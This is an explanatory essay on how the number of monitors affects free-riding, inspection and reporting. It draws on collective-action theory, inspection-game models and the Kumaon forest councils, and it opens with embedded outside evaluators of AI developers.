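# How the number of monitors affects inspection, free-riding and reporting, from village forests to frontier AI auditors

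## What is being counted when monitors are counted

Monitoring means checking another party's conduct. It takes time and money, and the people who benefit from it usually outnumber the people who do it. Social scientists have long studied how communities monitor shared forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, and the same questions now arise over artificial intelligence. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff from four outside organisations examine its safety work from within, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It is unclear whether four such evaluators would find or publish more than one would. Having more people check should help, but each evaluator may leave some of the work to the other three, and all of them depend on OpenAI for what they get to see.

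Here, a monitor is anyone, whether called a guard, auditor or evaluator, who inspects the conduct of another person or firm (the inspected party). An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI developer with access to non-public systems, records or staff.

### A forest and its guard

Suppose that twenty households cut firewood in one forest. The forest is a common-pool resource, which means that it is hard to keep people out (a fence would cost more than the wood is worth) and that what one person takes is no longer available to others. The households agree to limit how many bundles each takes. A household that exceeds its limit while its neighbours keep to theirs is free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit (here, a forest that grows back) while leaving others to make the sacrifices it requires.

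Somebody has to watch the forest, but watching uses up evenings and confronting a neighbour is unpleasant. Every household benefits from the watching, whoever does it. A household that keeps to its allowed bundles but never takes a turn on patrol is engaged in second-order free-riding, because it leaves others to monitor or punish those who break the rules. *Governing the commons* (Ostrom, 1990) quotes the social theorist Jon Elster on why this looks as hard to solve as the original problem. Punishing is nearly always a burden on the punisher, while the benefits are spread thinly over everybody. The village could reward people for punishing, but then someone must provide the rewards, and each household would again prefer to leave that to others.

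The economist Mancur Olson had already made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He held that rational, self-interested people will not act on a common interest unless the group is quite small, someone coerces them, or each contributor gets a separate reward. Many of his contemporaries assumed that a common interest was enough. Olson wrote that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests".

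In his reasoning for small groups, a member gains by paying the entire cost of a shared good alone whenever F × V is greater than C, where V is the good's value to the whole group, C is its cost, and F is the fraction of the value that reaches that member. Suppose a guard costs 100 for the season and saves wood worth 1,000. With five equal households, each receives 200 of the value, so any one of them could hire the guard alone and gain 100. With twenty equal households, each receives 50, and none will hire the guard alone. A household also can't hire half a guard for half the money, because the wage is a lumpy cost, meaning that spending below a minimum achieves nothing.

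If the shares are unequal and one of the twenty households draws 15 per cent of the value, that household will pay 100 to save 150, and the other nineteen will get a guarded forest without paying. Olson called this tendency the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell objected in 1988, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, that the effect of group size depends on how the cost of the good changes as the group grows. Olson is right, they argued, when each new member needs as much extra supply as the last. Their example is a university department whose members share computer terminals. One more terminal does a tenth as much for its buyer in a department of 100 as in a department of 10. But a bridge costs the same however many people cross it, so a larger group does better because it is more likely to include someone willing and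 able to pay. If one person in a hundred fits that description, the chance that a group of n people includes at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance is about 10 per cent for a group of 10, 63 per cent for a group of 100, and almost 100 per cent for a group of 1,000.

A forest guard resembles both the terminal and the bridge. His wage does not rise when a household moves in, but the wood is finite, so a newcomer's share leaves less for everyone else. In the sums above, the village grew from five households to twenty while the wood stayed at 1,000, and each household's stake became too small to justify hiring the guard. If the forest had grown with the village and one guard could still patrol it, each household would have kept its stake of 200, and any of the twenty would have hired him. The number of households alone therefore does not determine whether a village will have a guard. Ostrom similarly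 distinguished the wood or water that users divide among themselves from the upkeep and enforcement that they enjoy jointly.

### Whom the monitors answer to

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used evidence from the field. She compared shared resources that their users had governed for generations, including Swiss and Japanese mountain commons and Spanish irrigation systems, with others that had failed, and identified eight features of those that lasted. The fourth is that monitors "are accountable to the appropriators or are the appropriators", where appropriators are the people who take wood, fish or water from the resource. This was surprising because, if Olson's claim held without exception, nobody should have volunteered to patrol. Ostrom recalled elsewhere that his claim had become known as the "zero contribution thesis".

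She offered several reasons why people did. Sometimes watching takes almost no effort. Where farmers take turns at an irrigation canal, the next farmer in line is already waiting for the water and will notice if the present one runs over time. Sometimes monitors are rewarded. Guards on the Spanish canals kept part of the fines, and the "detectives" of the Japanese commons kept the sake they collected from offenders. Villagers who are willing to obey the rules as long as others do also need to know whether others are obeying, and they can find out by walking the boundary.

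A guard who keeps part of a fine receives the separate reward that Olson allowed for, so Ostrom's cases are stronger evidence against Olson's pessimism than against his logic.

In 1990 Ostrom called her list "quite speculative". In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she reported that Michael Cox, a graduate student, had coded 33 papers by other scholars that tested the features in the field, and that 24 of them supported the list moderately or strongly. The tally covers all eight features together, so it is weak support for any one of them. A study of 130 forests in a dozen countries by Coleman and Steed, which she also cites, is more relevant. It found that local users with a recognised right to harvest were more likely to monitor one another, and that forests were in better condition where they did. The causation could partly run the other way, since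 users have more reason to watch a healthy forest. By 2009 Ostrom had also loosened her wording to say that monitors should be "at least partially accountable" to the users.

This evidence concerns who a forest's monitors were and who could dismiss them, not how many there were. Who the monitors are matters for the comparison with AI, because "insider" means something different in each setting. In its summary of Ostrom's work, the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* credits insiders with the better monitoring and enforcement. Those insiders are people who lose firewood when a neighbour cheats, whereas an embedded evaluator works inside the party being inspected.

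### Payers, monitors and rivals

In monitoring, "group size" covers at least three quantities that can vary independently, though writers on collective action often treat it as one.

The number of payers is how many people share the cost of one monitoring arrangement. If a hundred households each help pay one guard's wage, there are a hundred payers. Olson's inequality and Oliver and Marwell's reply are both about payers.

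The number of monitors is the number of parties that inspect the same conduct by the same party. If a hundred households pay two guards to patrol the same boundary, there are two monitors and a hundred households paying for them. Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong describes villages where every user takes a turn on watch and villages where a levy on all users pays for hired monitors. A village could switch from taking turns to hiring two guards while its number of households stayed the same.

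Monitors add to the count only when they watch the same conduct. If two guards each take half of a forest, each half has only one monitor, and neither guard will catch what the other overlooks. OpenAI's four evaluators may be closer to this case, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company gave them largely separate assignments.

The number of rivals is the number of auditors competing to be chosen by the party they would inspect. If a company invites five accounting firms to bid for its audit and hires one, there are five rivals and one monitor. The village forest is a poor comparison here because a household the guard suspects is only one of a hundred that decide whether he keeps his job, whereas the company chooses its auditor alone.

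Olson noticed that whether a group welcomes newcomers depends on what the group is for. Firms that sell in the same market want fewer competitors, because they lose sales to one another. A lobbying association wants as many members as it can get, because each new member reduces what the others have to pay. The same firms may try to keep a newcomer out of their market while recruiting it to campaign for a tariff. People who pay for a shared guard are like the association's members, since another payer makes the guard cheaper for everyone. Rival auditors are like the competing firms, and adding one puts somebody's fee at risk, which gives that auditor a reason to please the client.

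A second forest guard may see what the first one missed, or may give the first one an excuse not to patrol. Game theorists model this free-riding with the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which one person's sacrifice benefits everyone, so each player hopes that another will make it. They model the conflict between guard and woodcutter with the inspection game, which is played between someone tempted to break a rule and a monitor who finds checking a burden.

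Claims about each of these numbers need their own evidence. Proof that large villages find it easier than small ones to pay for a guard would not show that two guards catch more thieves than one, let alone that a company with five bidders for its audit gets a stricter audit than a company with two.

### Inspecting, paying and reporting

A village with a monitoring system on paper can also lose its forest in several ways. The households may fail to share the cost, so the guard leaves halfway through the season. The guard may collect full pay but not inspect. Or he may patrol the boundary every night, see his cousin felling a tree, and not report it. A larger levy solves the first problem but not the third.

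Reporting is the easiest act to take for granted, perhaps because some reports take so little effort. Oliver and Marwell give the example of a power cut. Many of the people affected assume that a neighbour will ring the electricity company, yet someone nearly always rings, and a bigger cut brings more calls in total even if a smaller share of households makes them. They give no figures, but the example is plausible. The caller, though, can see that the lights are off without investigating, and offends nobody by ringing. The guard has already spent his night finding out about his cousin, and will offend him by reporting it.

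A third-party auditor of a frontier AI developer (a company building the most capable AI models) is an outside body that checks the developer's claims or conduct, for instance by testing models and reading internal records, and reports on them. The developer controls the models, records, code, staff and computing power that the auditor needs, so it decides the auditor's access, meaning what the inspected party lets a monitor see and use. Boise State Public Radio reported that at OpenAI, evaluators from Apollo Research must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance.

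An evaluator's agreement can prevent it from reporting what it finds. According to Apollo's account of its agreement with OpenAI, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest. If a second evaluator under the same clause heard the same thing from the same employee and had no other way to confirm it, it could publish no more than the first.

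## What game theory predicts when monitors are added

Suppose two guards watch the same forest boundary, and neither knows each night whether the other has gone out. One patrol is enough to save the trees, so each guard would rather stay in bed unless the other is doing the same. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modelled situations like this as a game and pointed out that it has no dominant strategy, meaning no choice that is best whatever the others do.

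### Everyone hopes that someone else will go

Suppose that n monitors each receive a benefit b if at least one of them inspects. Anyone who inspects bears the full cost c, which is less than b, even if others inspect on the same night. Nobody can do only part of an inspection. The monitors all decide at the same time, without consulting each other.

A lone monitor always inspects, because b − c is positive. With two or more monitors, it is an equilibrium for one to always inspect and the others never to, because no monitor could do better by changing only their own behaviour. But there are n such equilibria, one for each monitor who could be the inspector, and monitors who have never spoken can't easily pick one. The only equilibrium in which they all behave alike is one where each decides at random whether to inspect.

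Call x the probability that a monitor stays idle. He will leave the decision to chance only if going and staying are worth the same to him. Going is worth b − c. Staying is worth b unless all the other n − 1 monitors stay idle too, which happens with probability x^(n−1), where ^ means "to the power of". Setting the two equal gives

b − c = b × (1 − x^(n−1)), and therefore x = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

Nobody inspects if all n monitors stay idle. The probability of that is x^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

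If an inspection costs 10 and the benefit is 100, then c/b is 0.1. With two monitors, each stays idle 10 per cent of the time, and nobody inspects 1 per cent of the time. With five, each stays idle 56 per cent of the time, and nobody inspects 5.6 per cent of the time. As the group grows, the chance that nobody inspects approaches c/b, here 10 per cent, but never exceeds it. That chance is much higher when inspections cost more. If the cost is 50, it is 25 per cent with two monitors and 42 per cent with five.

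Larger groups do slightly more inspecting in total, but they spread it unevenly across nights. In the example with a cost of 10, two monitors carry out an average of 1.8 inspections a night, and a very large group carries out 2.3. In the very large group, four or more monitors inspect on one night in five, and none inspect on one night in ten.

Each monitor's expected payoff stays at b − c, or 90, when more monitors are added, which is what he would get by patrolling every night. Diekmann noted that the randomised equilibrium yields very low payoffs, which the players could avoid by communicating freely.

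Real people follow the formula only loosely. In Kopányi-Peuker's *Yes, I'll do it* (2018), people played the game once in groups of 3 to about 100, with two ratios of cost to benefit. Their willingness to volunteer did not consistently rise or fall as groups grew, whereas under the formula it should fall steadily. The higher cost discouraged people only in the smallest groups.

Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, shows that the predictions change if some players dislike uncertain odds. The chance that somebody volunteers may still fall as a small group grows, but it reaches certainty in larger groups, where some people always volunteer and others never do. The large-group result offers little reassurance when only a few monitors watch the same party. The exact percentages above are therefore less reliable than the reasoning behind them, which is that a monitor has less reason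 to act when others might.

### When the woodcutter is watching the guards

So far we have assumed that there is something to inspect every night, whatever the guards do. But a real woodcutter chooses whether to come, and he is more likely to come if he thinks the guards are asleep. Adding his choice to the model gives the inspection game with several monitors.

Suppose that he gains g from a violation that nobody detects and loses F if somebody catches him. (F here is a fine, and has nothing to do with the fraction in Olson's inequality.) Assume for now that an inspection always reveals a violation, and call D the chance that at least one monitor inspects. By violating, he can expect (1 − D) × g − D × F. By obeying the rules he gets zero. The two are equal when

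D = g/(g + F).

The number of monitors does not appear in this formula. If the gain equals the fine, for example, D is 50 per cent whether there is one guard or fifty. The woodcutter cares only how likely he is to be caught, not how many guards there are. If D were higher than g/(g + F), he would stop felling trees, patrols would find nothing, and the guards would stop going out. If D were lower, he would come every night, and the guards, sure of finding him, would go out more often. g/(g + F) is the only value of D at which neither side has a reason to change.

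Each guard therefore patrols less often as the number of guards grows. The chance that all n guards stay idle must remain 1 − D, so each stays idle with probability (1 − D)^(1/n). When D is 50 per cent, a lone guard patrols on half of all nights, each of two guards on 29 per cent, and each of five on 13 per cent.

The violation rate, v, follows from the guards' side of the bargain. Let b now be the loss that each guard avoids if somebody catches a violation. A particular guard's patrol makes a difference only if the woodcutter comes and all the other guards are idle. The chance of the first is v and the chance of the second is (1 − D)^((n−1)/n). A guard is willing to leave his patrol to chance when the patrol's cost equals its expected benefit:

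c = b × v × (1 − D)^((n−1)/n), and therefore v = c / (b × (1 − D)^((n−1)/n)).

When g = F and c/b = 0.1, the woodcutter breaks the rules on 10 per cent of nights with one guard, 14 per cent with two and 17 per cent with five. The rate approaches 20 per cent as the number of guards grows. Half of all violations go undetected however many guards there are, so undetected violations rise from 5 per cent of nights towards 10 per cent.

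This is because a guard with four colleagues knows there is a 43 per cent chance that one of them would catch the woodcutter anyway. His own patrol is then worth only 57 per cent as much as if he worked alone, so violations have to be about 1.7 times as common before he will patrol.

The number of guards also determines whether a heavier fine reduces violations. With one guard, the violation rate is c/b, so a larger F leads to fewer patrols and the same number of violations. With several, violations fall because fewer patrols leave each guard less able to rely on the others. If the fine is three times the gain, D falls to 25 per cent, and five guards face violations on 12.6 per cent of nights instead of 17.

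*Inspection Games for Selfish Network Environments* (Gianini, Mayer and colleagues, 2012) derives the same formulas, in different symbols, for computer networks, where a machine that should pass on other machines' messages may drop them to save its own capacity. The paper's commentary says that both inspections and violations become rarer as inspectors join. Each inspector does inspect less often, but violations become more common, because the paper's formula divides the single-inspector violation rate by a number smaller than one.

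Gianini and colleagues also allow for inspections that miss a violation. If each inspection succeeds only 80 per cent of the time, every violation rate above is divided by 0.8, which raises it to 12.5 per cent with one guard and almost 22 per cent with five. Guards inspect more often to make up for their misses, but each inspection is worth less to them.

Verbeck (2018), in *The Inspection Game in Science*, reached the same result for scientific papers. In Verbeck's model, a researcher whose project has failed can publish a faked success, and any reader can spend time and effort checking it. When the researcher sometimes cheats and the readers sometimes check, adding readers leaves the chance of exposure unchanged but makes fraud more common. If checking takes more effort than exposure is worth to a reader, nobody checks, however many readers there are. If punishment is so weak that the researcher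 always cheats, the readers face the plain volunteer's dilemma, and the chance of exposure falls as their number grows.

An inspected party may therefore want more monitors. In an extension of Verbeck's model, a researcher can fake either a modest result, which interests only specialists, or a spectacular one, which interests everybody. The spectacular fraud draws more readers, but each leaves more of the checking to the others, so the researcher is less likely to be exposed. Verbeck warns that a larger readership could also raise the reward for exposing a fraud, which would make exposure more likely. The model shows only that having many monitors doesn't by itself guarantee scrutiny.

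### Monitors who keep up their effort

These predictions depend on monitors choosing their own effort and cutting it when others join. If monitors instead keep working as before and detect violations independently, adding more of them can sharply raise the chance of detection. When n monitors each detect a violation with probability p, at least one of them does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, four monitors who each detect half of all violations together detect 94 per cent.

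Effort would have to fall a lot to cancel this gain. Four monitors do no better than one only when each one's chance of detection has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.16. If each one's chance drops to 0.25, the four together still have a 0.68 chance of detection. So evidence that monitors work a little less hard in a group would not show that adding them is useless.

In the inspection game, 0.16 is also the probability that each of four guards patrols when the gain equals the fine. The woodcutter in that game adjusts until free-riding exactly cancels the benefit of having more guards. An exact cancellation would be a coincidence among monitors whose employers set their workload.

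Fixed effort can also change what the woodcutter does. Suppose an enforced contract makes each guard patrol on 30 per cent of nights, chosen at random. If the gain from violating equals the fine, violating pays as long as the risk of being caught is below 50 per cent, so a single guard does not deter the woodcutter. A second guard on the same contract raises the risk to 51 per cent, and the woodcutter stops. When guards choose their own hours, by contrast, adding a second one makes violations more common.

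Inspectors of oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico come fairly close to this situation, since the US government employs them and tells them where to go. They travel by helicopter, and when bad weather closes one part of a district, inspectors due there may join colleagues elsewhere. In *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence*, Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013) examined 2,008 inspections between 2003 and 2010. They used variation in the wind to separate the effect of an extra inspector from the habit of sending larger teams to worse platforms.

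An additional inspector led to 0.243 more orders per inspection to shut down a whole platform, when the average inspection led to 0.034. The true effect could be much smaller, since the margin of error spans about 0.03 to 0.46. The effects on warnings and on orders to shut off a single piece of equipment were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Muehlenbachs and colleagues reasoned that extra inspectors would notice more, which should increase every kind of sanction, and that a team might also be harder for an operator to pressure than one person. They quote the sort of remark inspectors hear, such as "there goes my bonus". The jump in the harshest sanctions fits the pressure explanation better, though it doesn't rule out the other. Either way, free-riding within the team did not cancel the benefit of adding an inspector.

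The study found no significant change in accidents over the following six or twelve months. It also can't test the game's main prediction, because the number of inspectors depended on the wind. A platform's operator could not have known that number in advance, and so had no chance to break more rules in response.

### Racing to find something first

A reward that goes only to the finder, such as the sake that Japanese village detectives received, makes free-riding less tempting because a guard who stays at home gets none of it.

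In *Opportunity Hunters*, Eilat, Neeman and Solan (2023) studied two players waiting for an event that happens at a random, hidden moment. Each player can check as often as he likes, each check has a cost, and each player can see when the other checks. The player who discovers the event gets one prize and the other player gets another. If the other player's prize is small, both try to check at the same early moments, and a random draw decides which one checks and bears the cost. If it is large, each prefers to let the other check first, so they delay and check at irregular times.

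Suppose the first of two monitors to find an event gets 100, the other gets nothing and each check costs 10. Both will check as soon as the chance that the event has happened reaches 10 per cent, because the expected reward then equals the cost. A lone monitor would wait longer, because nobody else could find the event first. In this game two monitors inspect more often than one, the reverse of the volunteer's dilemma.

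When the other player's prize is already large, increasing it further does not benefit the players, because longer delays cancel out the whole increase. Eilat and colleagues conclude that a designer should make inspections cheaper instead. Their result covers only two players, though, and the event those players look for is more like a machine developing a fault than a woodcutter timing his cutting to avoid the guards.

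Adding a finder's reward to the inspection game, in which the woodcutter responds to the chance of inspection, reduces violations because guards will now patrol even when violations are rare. The chance that somebody inspects remains g/(g + F), since the woodcutter's gain and fine have not changed. The table uses the earlier figures (a cost of 10, a shared benefit of 100 and a fine equal to the gain) and adds a private reward of 100.

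| Private reward | 1 monitor | 2 monitors | 5 monitors | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 14% | 17% | 20% |
| 100 to every monitor who finds the violation | 5% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| 100 to the first finder only | 5% | 6.4% | 7.4% | 8.2% |

*Share of nights on which the woodcutter violates the rules. In the last row, everyone who inspects is equally likely to be first.*

Either reward cuts violations by at least half and removes most of the harm done by extra monitors. A prize for the first finder works less well than a reward for every finder, because a guard who expects competition may patrol and still lose the prize. Verbeck found the same for two readers of a scientific paper. Fraud was more common when they had to compete for the credit than when each could earn all of it. This is consistent with Eilat and colleagues, because rewarding only the first finder is still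 better than rewarding nobody, even though it is worse than rewarding everybody in full.

Verbeck also points out that some readers already have an incentive to expose bad papers. A scientist committed to a rival theory gains more from exposing a bad paper than a scientist whose work builds on that paper, so Verbeck recommends having a fair share of devil's advocates among the readers.

### Settling who goes

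The volunteer's dilemma is hard because nobody knows whose job it is to inspect, but differences in cost can settle that. Suppose inspecting costs one monitor 10 and another 50, and the benefit to each is still 100. If both know this, it seems natural for the first to inspect every time and the second never to inspect. This is an equilibrium in which the forest is always watched.

If they randomise instead, the monitor with the higher cost, strangely, inspects more often. Each monitor must stay idle just often enough to keep the other undecided, so the one with the low cost stays idle half the time and the one with the high cost only a tenth of the time. This leaves 5 per cent of the time when nobody inspects. People seem unlikely to settle on this when the low-cost monitor could do the inspecting, but monitors who don't know each other's costs may not see that option. For an auditor, the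 cost of reporting can include losing access to the inspected party, and colleagues may be unable to judge that cost from outside.

Costs may also depend on how many people act. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, considers the case where the cost of volunteering falls steeply with each additional volunteer. If the initial cost is low enough, the chance that somebody acts can then rise with group size. Signing a joint complaint might work like this, since it is harder for the inspected party to retaliate against five signatories than against one. Patrolling a boundary probably wouldn't, because having other guards out doesn't make the work less uncomfortable.

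If guards take turns, one guard is responsible for each night. He knows that nobody else will patrol if he stays at home, and if trees disappear, the others know who was on duty. In the inspection game, naming one guard for each night lowers the violation rate with five guards from 17 per cent to 10 per cent, the same as with a lone guard. The other four have no reason to join him, because their patrols would usually be wasted. A rota removes the harm of having more monitors, but it doesn't make five better than one unless someone also makes each guard go out more often than he would choose to.

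Dividing up the boundary also leaves each guard with nobody to free-ride on, but it gives up the benefit of overlapping patrols. If four guards each patrol a quarter of the boundary and catch half of the violations there, together they catch half of all violations. They would catch 94 per cent if each patrolled the whole boundary just as carefully, but that would take four times the work.

### Mistakes in common

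The 94 per cent figure also depends on the guards' mistakes being unrelated. If they all learned to patrol from the same person, they may all overlook the same path. Suppose that 30 per cent of violations happen where no guard ever looks, and that each guard still catches half of all violations by doing better elsewhere. Four guards then catch about 70 per cent instead of 94. A fifth guard with the same training would add almost nothing, and neither would more effort from the first four, because none of them looks where nearly all the remaining violations happen.

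One monitor may also tend to catch what another misses. Verbeck lists as a limitation of his model that readers' chances of finding an error may not be independent, and suggests that they may be negatively correlated. In the extreme case, two monitors who each catch half of all violations, but never the same ones, together catch them all. A second monitor with different training or different records may therefore add more than several who repeat the first one's work. He also has less reason to skip inspections, since he knows that the others are likely to miss what he would find.

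## Forest guards in Kumaon: how many households can pay for a monitor

In these games the guards have already been hired, but many villages in Kumaon, a hilly region of northern India, have struggled to pay for even one. *Group Size and Collective Action* (Agrawal and Goyal 1999, published in a journal in 2001) examines how the number of households in a village affects whether it can hire a forest guard, and concludes that medium-sized villages do best while small and large ones do badly.

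### The forest councils

The villages in the study run their forests through elected councils, whose history Agrawal recounts in *Group Size and Successful Collective Action*, a chapter about five of them. Between 1910 and 1917 the British colonial government transferred 2,500 square kilometres of forest to its Forest Department and restricted grazing and cutting. Villagers protested, often violently, and in 1931 the government allowed them to form councils and manage some of the forests themselves. By the 1990s nearly 3,000 councils controlled 35 per cent of Kumaon's hill forests.

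Households depend on these forests for firewood, fodder, animal bedding, manure and building timber. The council makes rules about how much they may take, chooses guards and fines people who break the rules. It pays for this mainly from households' contributions for forest products. Some forests also yield pine resin for sale, but legal changes in 1976 put the net income from commercial sales into a fund run by the Deputy Commissioner, a senior district official. Sixty per cent of it went to the district council and the Forest Department, and the village could spend the rest only on approved public works. A council that wanted a guard therefore had to raise most of his wage from its own households.

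### Why a household would pay

Olson asked when one household would gain enough from a guard to pay the whole cost itself. Agrawal and Goyal instead consider a village where households share the cost. The council decides how much guarding to buy and what fee to charge each household. A household that doesn't pay loses its use of the forest, but only if the guard catches it there. Each household therefore compares the fee with what it can expect to lose by not paying.

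A little algebra reproduces the argument. Suppose that a season's use of the forest is worth V to each household, that the fee is f, and that the guard has a chance q of catching and excluding a household that has not paid. Paying leaves the household with V − f. Not paying leaves it with (1 − q) × V on average. The household will pay as long as

f ≤ q × V.

A village of n households can therefore raise at most n × q × V. Call C(n) the cost of enough guarding to keep the risk at q in a village of that size. The village can sustain a guard only if each household's share of the cost is no more than it is willing to pay:

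C(n)/n ≤ q × V.

If a forest is worth 80 rupees (Rs 80) a season to each household and a guard catches half of those who haven't paid, no household will pay more than Rs 40. If the guard costs Rs 800, the village needs at least 20 households. This minimum exists because a village can't hire part of a guard. If it could, a smaller village could buy less guarding.

If the cost of a guard were fixed, each extra household would reduce what the others pay, as with Oliver and Marwell's bridge, and no village would be too large. But in *Group Size and Collective Action*, Agrawal and Goyal argue that the cost of guarding rises faster than the number of households. They link this to imperfect excludability, meaning that a village can only partly keep people who haven't paid out of the forest. An earlier version of the study assumed that keeping them out becomes harder as the village grows. That seems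 plausible, since a guard can remember which of 15 households have paid but may lose track of 150.

To see how this creates an upper limit, suppose that keeping the risk of exclusion at one half costs a village of n households Rs 800 + 0.25 × n². The squared term is small in a small village, but as the village grows it eventually outweighs the savings from sharing the Rs 800 among more households.

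| Households | Total cost (Rs) | Cost per household (Rs) | Will households pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 825 | 82.50 | No |
| 24 | 944 | 39.33 | Yes |
| 57 | 1,612 | 28.28 | Yes |
| 136 | 5,424 | 39.88 | Yes |
| 175 | 8,456 | 48.32 | No |

*An invented example in which no household will pay more than Rs 40.*

Villages with between 24 and 136 households can sustain a guard, and the cost per household is lowest at about 57 households. If the total cost rose by a fixed amount per household, say as 800 + 14 × n for n households, any village with 31 or more households could sustain one.

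Agrawal and Goyal's two propositions are that groups below a certain size can't sustain monitoring if it has a minimum cost, and that groups above a certain size can't sustain it either if its cost also rises faster than membership. The version here assumes that households are alike and care only about their own gain, that the guard does the work he is paid for, and that the council excludes anyone he catches.

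The limits on village size depend on the value of the forest. If a season's use is worth Rs 120 instead of Rs 80, villages of 15 to 225 households can sustain a guard. If it is worth Rs 56, no village can, because even the lowest share of the cost is slightly more than the Rs 28 that a household would pay. So "medium-sized" means between the two limits for a given forest, and a village size that works for one forest may not work for another.

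A village between the limits may still have no guard. If each household expects the others not to pay, it also expects that no guard will exclude it, so it has no reason to pay. The model identifies villages that could keep a guard once households expect one, but it doesn't explain how they come to expect one.

### What 28 councils raised

Agrawal and Goyal collected data on 28 councils in villages of 10 to 175 households. Ten villages were small (30 households or fewer), 15 were medium-sized and three were large (more than 100). They compared how often each council met, how much it budgeted for protecting the forest and how much each household contributed.

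A guard cost about Rs 200 a month, and hiring one for less than the four winter months was useless, so the minimum cost was Rs 800. Split among seventy households, this came to about Rs 11 each. Ten households would have had to pay Rs 80 each, more than the highest contribution recorded in any of the villages (Rs 74.30).

Their table of results lists 13 councils with protection budgets above Rs 800, 12 in medium-sized villages and one in a large village. Their text gives the number as eight, but the table is probably more reliable because it gives the budgets themselves.

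| Size of village | Councils | Budget above Rs 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 households or fewer | 10 | 0 |
| 31 to 100 households | 15 | 12 |
| More than 100 households | 3 | 1 |

*A recount from Agrawal and Goyal's table of budgets.*

The gap between small and medium-sized villages is very unlikely to be due to chance. If 12 successes had fallen at random among the 25 small and medium-sized villages, the chance of all 12 being in medium-sized villages would be less than one in 10,000. The evidence about large villages is much weaker. If 13 successes had fallen at random among the 18 medium-sized and large villages, the three large ones would have had at most one success about 17 per cent of the time. One more large village with a well-funded guard would have removed most of the evidence for an upper limit on village size.

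### Can small villages really not afford a guard?

At the highest contribution, Rs 74.30 per household, 11 households could have raised Rs 817, enough for a guard. A village of 30 households needed only about Rs 27 from each. The very smallest villages therefore could not afford a guard, but the minimum cost does not by itself explain why all ten small villages failed to raise enough.

Agrawal gives more detail on five of the councils, chosen at random from the 11 in one administrative block.

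| Village | Households | Council formed | Meetings a year | Yearly budget (Rs) | Paid per household (Rs) | Needed for a guard (Rs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokhri | 10 | 1989 | 2 | 300 | 30 | 80 |
| Tangnua | 21 | 1988 | 4 | 500 | 24 | 38 |
| Kana | 25 | 1991 | 4 | 670 | 27 | 32 |
| Kotuli | 50 | 1962 | 8 | 1,750 | 35 | 16 |
| Bhagartola | 70 | 1939 | 12 | 3,800 | 54 | 11 |

*The last column divides Rs 800 by the number of households.*

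Kana's households were about Rs 5 a year short, less than a guard's daily pay. At the rate Kotuli's households paid, Kana could have afforded a guard, and Tangnua would have been within Rs 65 of affording one. Only Pokhri was far short of the money needed. These figures assume that the whole budget could go to a guard, so the real gaps may have been somewhat larger.

Contributions per household were highest in the largest of the five villages, whereas they would have fallen with village size if the villages had only been splitting a fixed bill. Kotuli and Bhagartola raised far more than the minimum, perhaps because a guard was already useful and households thought it worth paying to keep him on for longer. A household in Kana may have held back because an extra rupee bought nothing unless enough neighbours also contributed. If so, having to raise a minimum sum also discourages contributions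 in villages that could just about afford a guard.

Agrawal's explanation is that small groups of poor households were unable, rather than unwilling, to spare the money. He notes that more than a third of residents helped to start the council in every village. That is weak evidence of willingness in the three small villages, because all three formed their councils after the law began to require a third of villagers to propose one. Proposing a council is also easier than paying for it every year. Agrawal distinguishes between forming a group and achieving its purpose, and suggests that small villages may have an advantage only in forming one.

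He also offers an explanation unrelated to splitting a wage. About 25 villages share the watershed where these five councils operate, and only 11 of those villages have councils. The others take wood and fodder illegally from their neighbours' forests and from government land. A small village has fewer people and less money for a dispute with outsiders. It may need help from the courts or from government officials, who usually have more urgent work. Since 1976, a council has needed the offender's agreement or the Deputy Commissioner's permission to impose even a small fine.

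When Agrawal asked the heads of 30 councils for their four most important problems, 32 per cent of their answers concerned low income, 45 per cent concerned rule-breaking and monitoring within the village, and 23 per cent concerned a lack of support from officials. With more money, councils might have solved some of the monitoring problems by paying guards. But a guard who catches someone from the next village is of limited use if the council can't make that person pay.

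Agrawal notes that villagers without a paid guard can patrol the forest themselves, which needs no minimum budget. The minutes of the three small councils list no rule-breakers, although members complained of rule-breaking when he interviewed them. This suggests that villagers there did little patrolling or did not report what they saw. The minutes of Kotuli and Bhagartola list offenders, the dates guards caught them and the fines. Anyone who compared only recorded violations would have concluded that people in the small villages broke the fewest rules.

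### Whether large villages fail

The two large villages below Rs 800 must have failed for a different reason. Each had more than 100 households, so it could have raised the minimum by collecting Rs 8 from each, far less than even the poorest-funded of Agrawal's five councils collected. Agrawal and Goyal's argument may explain why they didn't. If a large village needs much more than the minimum to keep non-payers out, households may doubt that the guard will ever catch non-payers and refuse to pay even a small fee. Rs 800 would then be too low a minimum for large villages, and the one that reached it may also have had too little guarding.

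But three villages are too few to show that this was the reason. Meetings may have been harder to organise, or the households in those villages may have needed the forest less. In his chapter, Agrawal proposed that success would increase with size and then decline once coordination became too difficult, but said he based the decline on earlier theory rather than on his cases. His largest village had 70 households, and most villages in the area had fewer than 200.

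The 28 councils show that the model can fit the pattern in the data, but they aren't an independent test of it, because the pattern helped to shape the model. Agrawal and Goyal (1997) presented the first version of *Group Size and Collective Action* at a forestry conference in Indonesia, with data on 21 villages. They began with the pattern and then looked for conditions under which a model would produce it. By 1999 they were presenting the model first and using the 28 councils to examine its conclusion.

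### Size and everything that comes with it

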